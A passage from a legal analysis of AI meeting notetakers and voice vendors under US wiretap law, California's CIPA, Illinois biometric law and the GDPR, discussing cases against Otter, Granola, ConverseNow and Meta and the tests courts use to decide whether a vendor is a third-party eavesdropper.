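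In federal court, plaintiffs still have to show a concrete injury, which the Gmail users in *Thele* failed to do. In the Otter case, Judge Eumi K. Lee accepted that recording, transcribing and retaining the plaintiffs' private conversations without consent was such an injury, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026).

### A call between New York, Texas and California

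Suppose Anna, in New York, runs a silent notetaker on a confidential business call with Ben in Texas and Carla in California. Only Anna knows about the notetaker.

| Law | Who must agree | What a violation could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Wiretap Act | Anna alone | Nothing, unless the crime-tort exception described below applies; then, by O'Connell's figures, the greater of $10,000 per violation or $100 per day |
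| New York and Texas | Anna alone | Nothing for the recording itself |
| California | Anna, Ben and Carla | $5,000 per violation or three times actual damages, and possible criminal penalties |

The law is unsettled on which state's rules govern the call. According to Bloomberg Government, many states apply the law of the place where the call is intercepted. That test may point to more than one state, because Anna's laptop picks up the sound in New York while the vendor may transcribe it on a server in another state.

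California has applied its own rule to recordings made elsewhere when they put Californians at a disadvantage. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), a brokerage's Atlanta office had recorded calls with clients in California. The California Supreme Court applied CIPA but refused damages for the past recordings because the firm might reasonably have relied on Georgia's one-party rule. Anna's employer is unlikely to receive the same leniency twenty years after that ruling.

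Anna is therefore safest asking both Ben and Carla. If she asks neither, Carla has a much stronger claim than Ben. Carla could seek $5,000 for the call, and perhaps more if a court counted breaches of sections 631 and 632 separately. If the three spoke every week, she could seek $250,000 for fifty recorded calls. O'Connell warns financial advisers that a client could bring such a claim directly against the firm that ran the notetaker.

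Ben's position is weaker because he would be suing from Texas under a California statute. According to O'Connell, the main CIPA claim in the Otter case survived for the plaintiffs from California.

A vendor's liability grows with the number of people its tool records. Recording 10,000 Californians once each would make it liable for $50 million at $5,000 a person, even if none of them had lost anything.

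### When a wrongful purpose cancels consent

The federal one-party rule has an exception that could help Ben as much as Carla. One participant's consent does not count if someone intercepts the communication "for the purpose of committing any criminal or tortious act". A tortious act is a civil wrong that the victim can sue over. In the clearest case, a person who records a phone call to blackmail the other party cannot rely on their own consent.

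The Otter plaintiffs argue that training AI models is the wrongful purpose. According to the law firm MoFo, they claim that Otter intercepted conversations in order to commit two torts, intrusion upon seclusion (a serious invasion of privacy) and conversion (taking another person's property), by using what people said to train its software for profit. The Granola plaintiff instead asserts, according to Bleicher and Landis, that Granola's violations of CIPA and other laws themselves defeat any reliance on the user's consent. If either argument succeeds, people across the country could bring a federal claim, including those in one-party states.

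On August 12, 2026, Barnes & Thornburg warned that the Granola claim might fail in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. That court requires a purpose other than the interception itself, and the firm thought the torts alleged in the complaint were essentially the recording. The leading decision, *Sussman v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1999), concerned a television programme that secretly filmed workers at a telephone psychic service. The court held that even if the filming was a tort, this did not show that the broadcaster had filmed in order to commit one.

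Inside Class Actions' *Court Dismisses Federal Wiretap Claim Premised on Crime-Tort Exception* (2026) reports a similar result in a 2026 case against the hospital group PeaceHealth. The plaintiff argued that PeaceHealth had violated her privacy and its duties under health privacy law, but the crime-tort exception requires a wrong that is "separate and secondary" to acquiring the information. The court dismissed her claim, though it let her amend it.

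District judges in California disagree about how strictly to apply the crime-tort exception. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Courts Expand ECPA Wiretapping Liability Through Crime-Tort Exception* contrasts *Lakes v. Ubisoft* (2025), where the judge required a purpose of committing a tort, with two decisions by Judge Susan Illston about advertising companies. Illston let the federal claims proceed because the alleged interception was itself an invasion of privacy. Frankfurt Kurnit argues that *Lakes* is right because a company that intercepts data to make money has the purpose of making a profit, which isn't a tort. In August 2025 a judge allowed a federal claim against the retailer Rack Room Shoes to proceed after dismissing an earlier version, according to the National Law Review's *RACK ROOM SHOES, INC. WIRETAP ACT CLASS ACTION SURVIVES MOTION TO DISMISS* (2025).

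Judge Lee ruled on Otter's motion the day after Barnes & Thornburg published its warning. O'Connell, a consultant to wealth managers, reports that Lee found the crime-tort theory plausible. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) does not mention this finding but confirms that the federal claim survived. That fits O'Connell's report, because without the crime-tort exception the account holder's consent would normally have defeated the claim.

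The ruling may help Chamberlain less than it first appears. Training a model happens after the recording, so the Otter plaintiffs can point to a further use that they say was wrongful. Chamberlain's claim that Granola's purpose was to break CIPA comes close to treating the recording itself as the purpose. But Granola also trains on customers' meetings by default, so her lawyers could rely on that instead. Lee decided only that the Otter plaintiffs had alleged enough to continue. They have yet to prove what Otter intended, and the Ninth Circuit may eventually read the law differently.

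### The RingCentral exception

A vendor can also fall outside the federal Wiretap Act if it captures communications as part of running a communication service. The Act does not cover interception by a provider of such a service "in the ordinary course of its business".

In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, a dental patient sued Heartland, which supports dental clinics, and its phone supplier, RingCentral. According to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Key ECPA decision outlines important exceptions to the Wiretap Act*, the phone system recorded, transcribed, summarised and analysed patients' calls, in part to help with scheduling. The patient, who sued only under federal law, said nobody had told her about the AI.

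On January 13, 2026, a federal judge in Illinois held that the patient had standing, because secret listening resembled an invasion of privacy that courts have long recognised, but dismissed her claim. According to Farley and Saladrigas (2026), in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*, the judge reasoned that listening and transcribing were essential to RingCentral's service because it sold an "AI-powered business communications platform". The patient wanted the court to require some link between the interception and the provider's business, while the defendants wanted it to exempt anything done for a legitimate business purpose. The judge found that RingCentral qualified for the exemption on either reading. Heartland also argued that it was a party to the calls, which could have defeated her claim, but the court did not need to decide that.

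How courts treat the use of conversations to improve AI matters most to bystanders. According to Wen, the court found that using call data to refine RingCentral's AI was "at minimum incidental" to providing the service. It distinguished cases in which a company used intercepted messages for targeted advertising, a separate line of business. In the Otter case, by contrast, the fact that conversations were used for training helped the plaintiffs.

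Otter and Granola would find it harder to use the exception. RingCentral carried the patient's call, whereas Otter and Granola listen to calls that Zoom or another company carries, so a court might not regard them as providing the communication service. Letting a company define its ordinary business is also a problem. If adding "AI-powered" to the description of a phone service makes analysis of every call essential, callers lose federal protection because of what the vendor chose to sell.

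The dismissal left the patient free to try again, and it did not concern state law. Farley and Saladrigas expect future plaintiffs to favour states with their own wiretap statutes, such as California.

### Does staying on the call count as consent?

Consent can be implied. The Department of Justice's *1055. Exceptions to the Prohibitions*, guidance for federal prosecutors, quotes a 1968 Senate report saying that people impliedly consent to security devices in banks and apartment houses. The department accepts implied consent where the interception protects people or an institution, goes no further than necessary, and one of the people communicating has received notice. In a companion page, *1054. Exceptions to the Prohibitions*, the department looks for circumstances showing that the person "knowingly agreed to the surveillance". Neither page binds a judge in a civil lawsuit, but the emphasis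 on knowledge is useful when considering consent to AI notetakers.

If Anna announces at the start of a call that her notetaker is recording and Carla keeps talking, Carla has very probably consented to the recording, but latecomers who missed the announcement have not. It is much harder to argue that Carla also agreed to training that nobody mentioned, an issue that also arises in Brewer's case against Otter.

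The lawsuit against SoundHound tests this last point. The caller was told that her call "will be recorded", but her lawyers argue that this gave no notice that an outside AI company was receiving her words and using them for its own purposes. Farley and Saladrigas think the familiar "this call may be recorded" may no longer be enough when a third party analyses the call live. Many businesses other than restaurants have played such messages for years, so a ruling for the caller would affect them too.

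A notice can also weaken a claim without producing consent. Once Carla has reason to expect a recording, the call may no longer be confidential, in which case section 632 would not apply even if she objected. Sections 631 and 632.7 don't require the call to be confidential, so she could still rely on them if they otherwise applied. Objecting aloud, and leaving if the recording continues, protects a bystander better than staying on in silence.

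It is an open question whether an extra name in a participant list is enough notice. Otter can at least argue that people saw its bot and stayed in the meeting. Barnes & Thornburg notes that Granola can't make this argument because its tool doesn't announce itself.

Ben may not really be able to leave if his manager called the meeting. Bloomberg Government advises getting a clear yes from everyone, which takes a minute at the start of a meeting. It also suggests a procedure for latecomers and for people who object or change their minds. Together, these steps would settle most of the doubts about consent to the recording, but not about consent to training unless the question mentions it.

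### Should one person's consent be enough?

Supporters of all-party consent believe people should control what happens to their words. When California passed CIPA, the legislature called new eavesdropping devices "a serious threat to the free exercise of personal liberties". Under a one-party rule, Carla has to trust every person she speaks to, and an AI notetaker makes that trust riskier because it can pass her words to a company she has never heard of.

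Some people have good reasons to record without asking. An employee whose manager harasses her in private, or tells her to falsify a safety report, will get no evidence if she asks permission to record. Texas lets her record the conversation anyway, but in California she might be committing a crime. CIPA also generally keeps unlawful recordings out of evidence, except to prove the violation itself, as the text on Justia shows for wiretaps under section 631. BillTrack50 mentions exceptions for gathering evidence of certain crimes, such as extortion and domestic violence, but these would not obviously cover the safety report. A one-party rule like Texas's also lets the manager record her, and he may benefit from it more than she does.

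The argument from disability is different because the user does not need secrecy. A deaf participant may depend on live captions, and someone with a memory impairment may need a transcript to follow up on what colleagues said. Bloomberg Government lists better access for people with different abilities or languages as a benefit of notetakers. If everyone must consent, any other participant can refuse and leave a disabled user unable to take part properly. Captions that disappear at once would not necessarily help, because section 631 forbids learning the contents of a communication, whether or not anyone keeps them.

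These are strong reasons to let a participant make a record for their own protection or access, but much weaker reasons to let the vendor reuse it. The employee with the dishonest manager does not need the vendor to train software on his voice, and captions work without a permanent copy on the vendor's servers. A legislature could allow one-party recording for these purposes and still require everyone's consent before a vendor uses the conversation for its own purposes. Neither the federal statute nor CIPA clearly makes this distinction, so judges are trying to make it using exceptions that Congress and California wrote for other technologies.

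### Windfall suits and SB 690

Businesses complain that CIPA now rewards people who have suffered no harm. The evidence comes mostly from lawsuits over website trackers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 690 (Caballero)* (2026), an official analysis of a bill to limit these suits, quotes figures from the bill's sponsor, the Alliance for Legal Fairness. The alliance counted about 600 lawsuits in early 2025 and 4,000 about eighteen months later, along with tens of thousands of demand letters. It also described a law firm that targeted about 40 plumbing and air-conditioning companies around Sacramento on behalf of one plaintiff, a lawyer who was not a customer of any of them.

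The alliance had an interest in making the problem look large, but the committee agreed that lawyers were abusing the statute. A small business facing $5,000 per website visit may pay to settle even a weak claim. But the committee traced most of the abuse to section 638.51, which covers *pen registers*, devices that log the numbers or addresses involved in a communication but not its contents. California added that section in 2015 with little thought for websites. Plaintiffs used section 631 less often in these cases, and section 632 much less. The figures are therefore weak evidence about lawsuits over AI notetakers, which concern what people said.

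As Senator Anna Caballero introduced it in February 2025, SB 690 would have exempted any "commercial business purpose" from CIPA's rules on wiretapping and recording, not just its rules on pen registers. Supporters argued that the California Consumer Privacy Act, a 2018 law that lets people opt out of the sale of their data, was a better way to regulate online business. They also warned that people tire of consent requests and click "I agree" without reading them.

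Privacy, civil liberties and immigrant groups opposed the bill. Law Firm Alliance's *SB 690 Moves Forward Amid Surge in California CIPA Website Tracking Lawsuits* describes their fear that a company could secretly switch on a microphone or change a Zoom setting and then cite a commercial purpose. Opponents also argued that an opt-out is little use when nobody has disclosed the company's presence. If a business ignores their choice under the 2018 law, individuals cannot sue and have to rely on the state to act.

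The committee shared much of this concern, noting that the exemption was not limited to websites and could cover any recording of a confidential conversation. The bill used the 2018 law's list of business purposes, which includes work to "improve, upgrade, or enhance" a company's own service. Otter or Granola could have argued that training a transcription model fit that description. The original bill might therefore have ended many bystanders' California claims against notetakers, although its supporters talked mainly about websites.

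The Senate passed the broad version 35–0 in June 2025, but it stalled in the Assembly. In July 2026, Caballero agreed to limit it to pen registers, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the narrower bill on September 30, 2026. Under the new law, only the state's attorney general can sue a private company for a pen-register violation on a website or app. The change also applies to pending claims in lawsuits that began within two years before the law takes effect. That should happen on January 1, 2027, the usual date for new California statutes.

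Carla can still sue over the contents of a call, at $5,000 per violation. Goodwin's *California Curbs CIPA “Pen Register” Suits* (2026) says the bill's difficult passage suggests that companies should not expect more relief from the legislature soon. The committee acknowledged that courts still struggle to apply section 631 to modern technology and suggested that lawmakers consider a fuller reform.

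## Is the vendor the user's tool or an eavesdropper?

Section 631 of CIPA exempts the participants in a conversation, so if Anna's notetaker is her tool, neither she nor its vendor violates that section. If the vendor is a separate listener, it needs Carla's consent as well as Anna's. Anna or her employer could then also be liable for helping it eavesdrop. Many lawsuits over AI that listens to calls therefore depend on how the court classifies the vendor.

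Even if the vendor is only a tool, Anna may still be liable, because section 632, which covers recording confidential conversations, applies to participants too.

### The tape recorder and the hidden listener

Judges trace the distinction to two California decisions from the landline era. Judge Susan Illston of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes both in her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) in *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, a case about AI that takes pizza orders.

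In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), a man taped his own phone conversation and later played the tape to others. An appeals court held that he had not broken section 631, because "only a third party can listen secretly to a private conversation". In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a woman asked someone to listen in on a call with her ex-husband, and the California Supreme Court held that the ex-husband had a valid claim against the listener. The court saw a substantial difference between repeating a conversation afterwards and letting "an unannounced second auditor" hear it live, whether that auditor was a person or a machine.

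An AI notetaker resembles both the tape recorder and the hidden listener. Anna runs it for her own use, but it sends Carla's words to a company while Carla is still speaking.

### The extension test and the capability test

*Graham v. Noom* (2021) is the leading case for treating the vendor as a tool. Noom, a weight-loss company, used software from FullStory to replay what visitors typed, clicked and scrolled through on its website. FullStory kept the recordings on its own servers, but the plaintiffs did not allege that FullStory used them for its own purposes. The judge compared the software to the tape recorder in *Rogers* and treated FullStory as an extension of Noom. Under this *extension test*, a vendor remains the user's tool as long as it handles the data only for the user.

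*Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023) concerned similar software, but the judge asked what the vendor could do with the recordings. Under this *capability test*, a vendor is a third party if it can use the communication for its own purposes, whether or not it does.

The judge in *Javier* relied partly on the wording of section 631. One clause forbids learning the contents of a message in transit, and a separate clause forbids using what the eavesdropper has learned. If a vendor broke the first clause only when it used the data, the second would be redundant. The judge also pointed out that the court in *Ribas* had not asked what the hidden listener meant to do with the information.

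A defender of the extension test could answer that the clause on use would still cover someone who exploits a message another person intercepted. The point about *Ribas* is harder to answer, since the ex-husband lost his privacy as soon as someone else was listening. Still, a person on the line understands every word, unlike a server that only stores a file.

Some judges have looked only at whether the vendor is a separate legal entity, which would make every outside supplier a third party. Illston found this approach less helpful.

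### Pizza orders and customer service calls

*Ambriz v. Google* shows how much the choice of test can matter. Callers sued Google under CIPA over the AI it supplies to businesses for customer calls. According to Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025), Google argued that it merely provided a tool, like a tape recorder. It said it had not trained its AI on the calls and could do so only with its business customers' permission. It also argued that any wiretapping was done by its software, which is not a "person" under the statute.

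On February 10, 2025, the judge applied the capability test and let the case proceed. Google would have had a much better chance under the extension test. But Google's restriction on training protected its business customers more than it protected callers, because a customer could lift the restriction without asking the caller.

In *Taylor*, the choice of test probably mattered less. Eliza Taylor of Oakland phoned a Domino's in Delano, California, and an automated voice thanked her for calling Domino's. She gave her name, address and credit card details, believing that only Domino's was on the line, but an AI assistant from ConverseNow was taking her order. ConverseNow operates in more than a thousand stores in 43 states, and its staff may listen in to help with complicated orders and teach the system to handle similar ones.

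ConverseNow argued that it was an extension of Domino's, and that it was a party to the call because Domino's had routed the call to its servers. On August 11, 2025, Illston rejected both arguments and let the claims under sections 631 and 632 proceed. WSGR Data Advisor's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025) notes that she adopted the capability test. However, she relied heavily on allegations of actual use. ConverseNow advertised on its website a "self-learning system" that improved by processing millions of conversations, and it stated in its privacy policy that it used information to improve its own products. A judge applying the extension test would very likely have let Taylor's case continue too.

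ConverseNow also argued that "there is no privacy or confidentiality interest in pepperoni, sausage, or mushrooms". Illston replied, in effect, that Taylor was suing over her card details rather than what she ordered, and that sharing personal and financial information was enough to allege a confidential communication at this stage.

A plaintiff whose calls are less sensitive may not get that far. A judge on the same court dismissed a lawsuit against Talkdesk, another call software supplier, because its alleged recording of customers' calls with clothing retailers was "simply not private or personal enough" to give the customers standing (Dissent, 2025, *Recording of Customer Service Call "Not Private or Personal Enough"*).

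On November 17, 2025, a federal judge in San Diego refused to dismiss a CIPA claim against Invoca, which sells software that analyses phone calls. Holland & Knight (2026) counts this among the first notable rulings on generative AI and privacy. The firm warned in May 2026 that judges had ruled for both plaintiffs and defendants and that no clear rule had emerged.

Plaintiffs now look for evidence in vendors' own documents. In the SoundHound case, according to Bleicher and Landis, the caller quotes the company's privacy policy to show that SoundHound uses conversations to improve its services and shares some information with data partners. She argues that this makes SoundHound a third party rather than an extension of the restaurant. A vendor that explains its training clearly therefore gives plaintiffs useful evidence, but an unclear policy makes it harder for the vendor to argue that anyone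 consented.

### What the judge decided about Otter

*In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation* applied these ideas to a meeting transcriber. Otter argued that it merely acted for the account holder or host. On August 13, 2026, Judge Eumi K. Lee let the main claims proceed and dismissed several others.

| Claim | What the plaintiffs allege | Result in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Wiretap Act | Otter intercepted their conversations, and the account holder's consent does not excuse it | Proceeds |
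| CIPA, eavesdropping | Otter listened in real time as a third party | Proceeds for every California plaintiff |
| CIPA, confidential communications | Otter recorded confidential conversations without everyone's consent | Plaintiffs must describe what the conversation was about |
| Illinois biometric privacy law | Otter collected voiceprints without the required notice and written release | Proceeds |
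| Federal and California computer-access laws | Otter gained unauthorised access to participants' computers | Dismissed, because the plaintiffs did not show a loss of the kind these laws require |
| Invasion of privacy | Otter intruded on private conversations | Proceeds only for a plaintiff who described a call with a medical provider |

O'Connell gives the fullest account of the individual claims, and MLex and Mealey's confirm the main results. The plaintiffs also sued for unfair competition, conversion and unjust enrichment, but O'Connell does not report what happened to those claims. Lee let the plaintiffs amend most of what she dismissed.

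Otter lost the argument that it was the user's tool because of its alleged use of the recordings. According to Baird Holm, Lee found that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Otter kept and used conversations for its own commercial purposes, including developing machine-learning models. This reasoning satisfies either test, because a vendor that trains on recordings for its own purposes is more than an extension of the user and is plainly capable of using them that way. The ruling therefore leaves open how Lee would treat a notetaker that does not train on recordings.

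The confidentiality requirement will make it harder for some bystanders to sue. Clifford Chance reports that a plaintiff must state facts about what was said and cannot simply call the conversation "private" or "sensitive". If Carla sued over her call with Anna, she would have to say something like "we negotiated the terms on which my firm would renew its contract". Plaintiffs therefore have to reveal a little of what they want to keep private, although the plaintiff with the medical call seems to have succeeded by saying what kind of conversation it was. Those who cannot do this may still have a claim under section 631.

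Lee decided that the plaintiffs could try to prove that Otter was a third-party eavesdropper, but has not found Otter liable for anything. When a defendant asks for dismissal, the judge must assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and draw reasonable inferences in their favour. Clifford Chance therefore goes too far when it writes that the court found Otter to be a third-party eavesdropper.

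To win, the plaintiffs will need evidence of what Otter's software captured, when it did so and how the company used the result. Otter can also argue that consent varies too much from person to person for a class action, an objection that defeated a proposed class action over Gmail in 2014. Dinzeo (2026) says in *AI changes the conversation around California's wiretap law* that the case is still at an early stage, but thinks the ruling offers clues about similar claims against ChatGPT and Grok.

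The ruling is also bad news for Granola, whose case is before the same court. Shortly before Lee ruled, Barnes & Thornburg predicted that a loss for Otter would be a very bad sign for a company whose tool sends no visible bot. Bleicher and Landis think that whether the software appears as a participant may not matter if a third party captures the conversation live.

### How the tests apply to three vendors

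Suppose Anna can choose between three AI notetakers for a confidential call with Carla. One vendor trains its models on the call. Another keeps the transcript on its servers but promises not to train on it. The third notetaker runs entirely on Anna's laptop and sends nothing to its vendor.

| Vendor | Extension test | Capability test | Carla's likely target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on recordings | Third party | Third party | The vendor, and perhaps Anna |
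| Could train but promises not to | Tool | Probably a third party, though judges may disagree | Perhaps the vendor, and Anna |
| Runs only on Anna's laptop | Tool | Tool | Anna |

Otter, for example, trains on recordings, as does Granola on its default settings for free and Business customers. Both say they remove identifying details first, but this seems unlikely to make either of them merely the user's tool, because a company that improves its product with Carla's anonymised words is still using them for its own purposes.

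The two tests can give different results for a vendor like Fireflies, which promises not to train on meetings. Under the extension test, that promise would be strong support for treating Fireflies as a tool, provided it doesn't otherwise use the data for its own purposes. Under the capability test, a judge would have to decide what "capable" means, because a company with the transcript on its servers could technically train on it even if a contract forbids it.

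Illston cites two earlier rulings that suggest different answers about who must show whether a vendor can reuse the data. In *Yockey v. Salesforce*, the judge adopted the capability test but found the plaintiffs' first complaint inadequate because it did not show that Salesforce could use customers' chats for anything except passing them to the business they were contacting. The plaintiffs succeeded after adding details of how Salesforce trained its AI on the chats. In *Gladstone v. Amazon Web Services*, the judge noted that there was "no evidence" that Amazon's call software was incapable of using the data for another purpose. Under *Yockey*, Carla has to show that the vendor can reuse her words, while the language in *Gladstone* comes close to requiring the vendor to show that it can't. However, the *Gladstone* plaintiff had also quoted terms that allowed Amazon to use calls to improve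 its AI.

Whether a customer can waive the vendor's promise may also matter. Granola turns off training by default for Enterprise customers, but a customer can change that default, so Granola could still get permission from someone other than Carla. Google's restriction in *Ambriz* had the same weakness. A contractual promise that no customer could waive would give the vendor a better argument that it was a tool.

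The notetaker on Anna's laptop is closest to a tape recorder under either test, because its maker never receives the conversation. This holds only if the software transcribes and summarises the call on the laptop, and no cloud backup or feedback report includes what Carla said. It would no longer hold if an update started uploading transcripts. Granola does not qualify, because it captures the sound on the device but sends it elsewhere for transcription.

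Carla would then have no case against the vendor under section 631, but Anna would still have a searchable record of the call. If Anna had recorded it secretly, Carla could sue her under section 632. So the vendor's classification determines what a company may receive but has little effect on what Anna may do with her copy.

### Voiceprints under Illinois law

The question of whether the vendor is a tool or an eavesdropper mostly does not arise under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), which restricts the collection of voiceprints, fingerprints and similar identifiers. According to ZwillGen, the law requires notice, a written release and a retention policy. Anna cannot sign a release for somebody else. If Dmitri had dialled in to the client call from Chicago and the vendor had made a voiceprint of him, his lack of an account would help him, because he would never have clicked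 "I agree".

Jasper and Michael Walker sued Otter under BIPA in August 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Otter.ai Handed BIPA Class Suit Over Voice Print Collection* (2025) reports that they want to represent everyone whose voiceprint Otter collected in Illinois in the previous five years. In the combined Otter case, the plaintiffs allege that the company uses voiceprints to recognise speakers across meetings.

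Katelin Cruz made similar allegations against Fireflies in December 2025. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Meeting Assistants and Biometric Privacy* describes her complaint about a virtual meeting a month earlier. Cruz had no Fireflies account. According to the National Law Review, she alleges that the software built a profile from her voice and attributed statements to her in the transcript, and that Fireflies had no published policy on how long it kept such data. Fireflies' promise not to train on meetings would not resolve her Illinois claims, because BIPA restricts collecting a voiceprint in the first place. The company also faces a lawsuit in California, *Parrinello v. Fireflies*.

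The harder question is whether these tools make voiceprints at all. BIPA does not define "voiceprint", as MediaPost's *Meta Can't Shake Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'* points out. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* warns that software may create one when it analyses features such as pitch, tone and cadence to attribute speech to a particular person.

Anna's notetaker can name Carla in a transcript without measuring her voice, by taking her name from the video platform. If it separates the voices on one call into "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2" and then discards the measurements, it has analysed her voice but may be unable to identify her. If it recognises her on the next call without any help, it has almost certainly kept something that works as a voiceprint.

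A lawsuit against Meta over voice recordings suggests that courts may focus on whether a vendor could identify people from their data rather than whether it did. In *Delgado v. Meta*, an Illinois user of Facebook and Messenger alleged that Meta had collected her voiceprint without permission. Meta argued that she had to show it had used the voiceprint. In 2024, Judge Illston ruled that Delgado only had to allege that collecting her biometric data made Meta "capable of determining" users' identities, according to Courthouse News. A federal judge in Illinois ruled similarly in *Lewis v. Maverick Transportation*, finding that the plaintiff did not have to allege that anyone used the data for identification, according to Troutman Pepper Locke.

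In May 2026, Illston refused to decide Delgado's case in Meta's favour without a trial. MLex's *Meta may be capable of identifying people based on voice recordings* (2026) reports that the two sides still disputed whether Meta could identify her from her recordings. Vendors can win on this point if the evidence supports them. In *Zellmer*, the Ninth Circuit ruled for Meta because its "face signatures" could not identify anyone. However, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California stressed in a *Delgado* opinion that this ruling came only after the parties had exchanged evidence. Otter and Fireflies may therefore have to disclose how their speaker labels work before a court can decide whether BIPA covers them.

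Existing customers may have a weaker case than people without accounts. In September 2026, Meta won dismissal of a California voiceprint lawsuit after a judge found that the plaintiff had authorised the use of his voice data (Kimery, 2026, *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*). That defence would be hard to use against Cruz or Dmitri, who never accepted any terms.

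### Does the capability test make every cloud service an eavesdropper?

Almost any company that carries or stores other people's data could misuse it. On Anna's call, the companies that host the bot, transcribe the sound, rent out the servers and run the video call might all be able to learn from Carla's words. If that ability alone made a company an eavesdropper, each of them could need Carla's consent, and the exemption for a participant's tools would cover little more than an actual tape recorder.

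Judges have usually asked for more than bare ability. In *Cody v. Ring*, the judge found allegations that a software company harvested chat transcripts too "generalized and vague" to satisfy the capability test. In *Williams v. What If Holdings*, the judge rejected a claim against a provider because the plaintiff had not alleged that the provider did more than store the data. The plaintiff must also show that the vendor intended to intercept the communication. Illston readily inferred intent because ConverseNow had tailored its software to Domino's phone system, but a company that only rents out server space could have a much stronger defence.

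A vendor that counts as a third party can still operate lawfully if people know about it and consent. Paul Hastings' *AI Transcription Tools* cites *Rojas v. HSBC Card Services* (2023), in which a California appeals court upheld the dismissal of CIPA claims partly because the plaintiff had impliedly consented to call recording.

CIPA remains somewhat unclear, although it is a criminal statute and a company should be able to tell in advance whether it is breaking the law. Judge Vince Chhabria made this point in *Doe v. Eating Recovery Center*, an October 2025 decision about tracking software on a treatment provider's website. Perkins Coie's *Court Grants Summary Judgment* reports that he called the statute badly drafted and resolved its ambiguities in the defendant's favour. He found that the tracking did not meet the requirement that a third party read a message in transit. Inside Class Actions'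 *California Court Grants Summary Judgment for Defendant* (2025) reports that he urged the legislature to "step up".

Chhabria's decision does not settle how to classify a vendor. The argument about transit would also be weaker for a notetaker that transcribes live speech. But a judge who resolved the ambiguity about third parties in the same way would probably prefer the extension test.

The extension test would be hard on bystanders because the vendor holds most of the relevant facts. Carla cannot tell whether a company has trained on her call. Plaintiffs have managed so far because Otter, ConverseNow and others describe their training publicly, but a more secretive company might escape liability. The capability test avoids this problem, but under a strict version, a vendor gains nothing by promising not to train, so it has one less reason to make a promise that would protect Carla.

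A sensible compromise would be to treat a vendor as unable to reuse conversations if something firmer than its current policy prevents reuse, such as a contract that neither the vendor nor its customer can waive, or software that deletes each conversation as soon as it delivers the transcript. Encryption that gave only Anna the key would be stronger still, but then the vendor's servers could not normally transcribe the call.

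## Does data protection law protect bystanders from private users?

In Europe, a bystander's protection depends first on who made the recording and why. The GDPR does not apply to a private person's purely personal activities, and lawyers disagree about whether those include wearing AI glasses among strangers. The GDPR does apply to companies, including those whose products private people use.

Three recordings made in the EU show how the rules work. Ben films his daughter's birthday party at home. Anna wears her Ray-Ban Meta glasses on the tram and asks Meta AI to translate the sign above Gita's head. A software firm uses an AI notetaker to transcribe its job interview with Dmitri.

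| Question | Ben's birthday video | Anna's glasses on the tram | Dmitri's job interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it personal data? | Yes | Yes, if Gita is identifiable | Yes |
| Does the household exemption apply? | Yes, unless he publishes the video | Disputed | No |
| Who is the controller? | Nobody, while the exemption applies | Meta, and perhaps Anna | The firm |
| What is the lawful basis? | Ben needs none | Hard to find | Probably legitimate interest |
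| What must the bystander be told? | Nothing under the GDPR | Who is recording and why, at the time | The same, which the firm can put in the invitation |
| What rights follow? | None against Ben under the GDPR | Access, erasure and objection, if Gita finds out | Access, erasure and objection, with exceptions |

### Nearly every recording contains personal data

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. Its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026), adopted on October 13, says that glasses process personal data whenever they capture, store or otherwise handle information about an identifiable person. Hamburg's data protection authority counts a recognisable face, distinctive clothing or a visible name badge as such information, PPC Land reports. It also counts what a wearer tells Meta AI about someone by name, so the glasses can process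 personal data about someone like Farid, whom others discussed in his absence, even if he appears in no picture.

The GDPR also covers pictures that Anna's glasses don't keep. Bitkom's *Leitfaden zu smarten Technologien wie Smart Glasses* (2026), a guide from Germany's digital industry association, distinguishes between making a recording and merely processing data to perform a function. This difference affects how intrusive a tool is, but not whether the GDPR covers it. If Meta's servers analyse Gita's picture for a second and then delete it, Meta has still processed her data.

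In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them were the candidate's personal data. The same reasoning should easily cover Dmitri's answers in the interview transcript and anything the interviewers say about him after he leaves.

The GDPR generally forbids processing health data, or biometric data used to identify someone, unless a specific exception applies. Anna's picture might fall under this stricter rule because of Gita's hospital letter. Hamburg's authority says that if Meta switched on face recognition, the rule would apply to both Anna and Meta.

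### Lindqvist, Ryneš and Buivids

The household exemption covers what an individual does "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Three Court of Justice rulings set its limits. They interpreted the same exemption in the 1995 directive, which the GDPR replaced.

Bodil Lindqvist, who taught confirmation classes in a Swedish parish, made web pages about her colleagues and mentioned that one had injured her foot. In 2003 the European Court of Justice held that the household exemption covers private and family life, but not publishing people's data on the internet for an indefinite number of readers.

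František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, put up a fixed camera after several attacks on his house. It also filmed the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. The footage led the police to two suspects, one of whom challenged the recording. In 2014 the Court held that surveillance covering even part of a public space was not purely personal. It added that a homeowner could have a legitimate interest in protecting his family and property, so losing the exemption did not make the camera illegal.

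Sergejs Buivids filmed Latvian police officers while he was giving a statement at a police station, then put the video on YouTube. In 2019 the EU Court of Justice held that the exemption for personal or household activities did not apply, but left open whether he could rely on the separate rules for journalism.

Under these rulings, Ben can send the party video to the children's grandparents without worrying about the GDPR, but if he posts it on a public account, he becomes the data controller and needs a lawful basis for showing other people's children. The EDPB makes the same distinction between sharing a picture only with a friend and sharing it with an indefinite audience.

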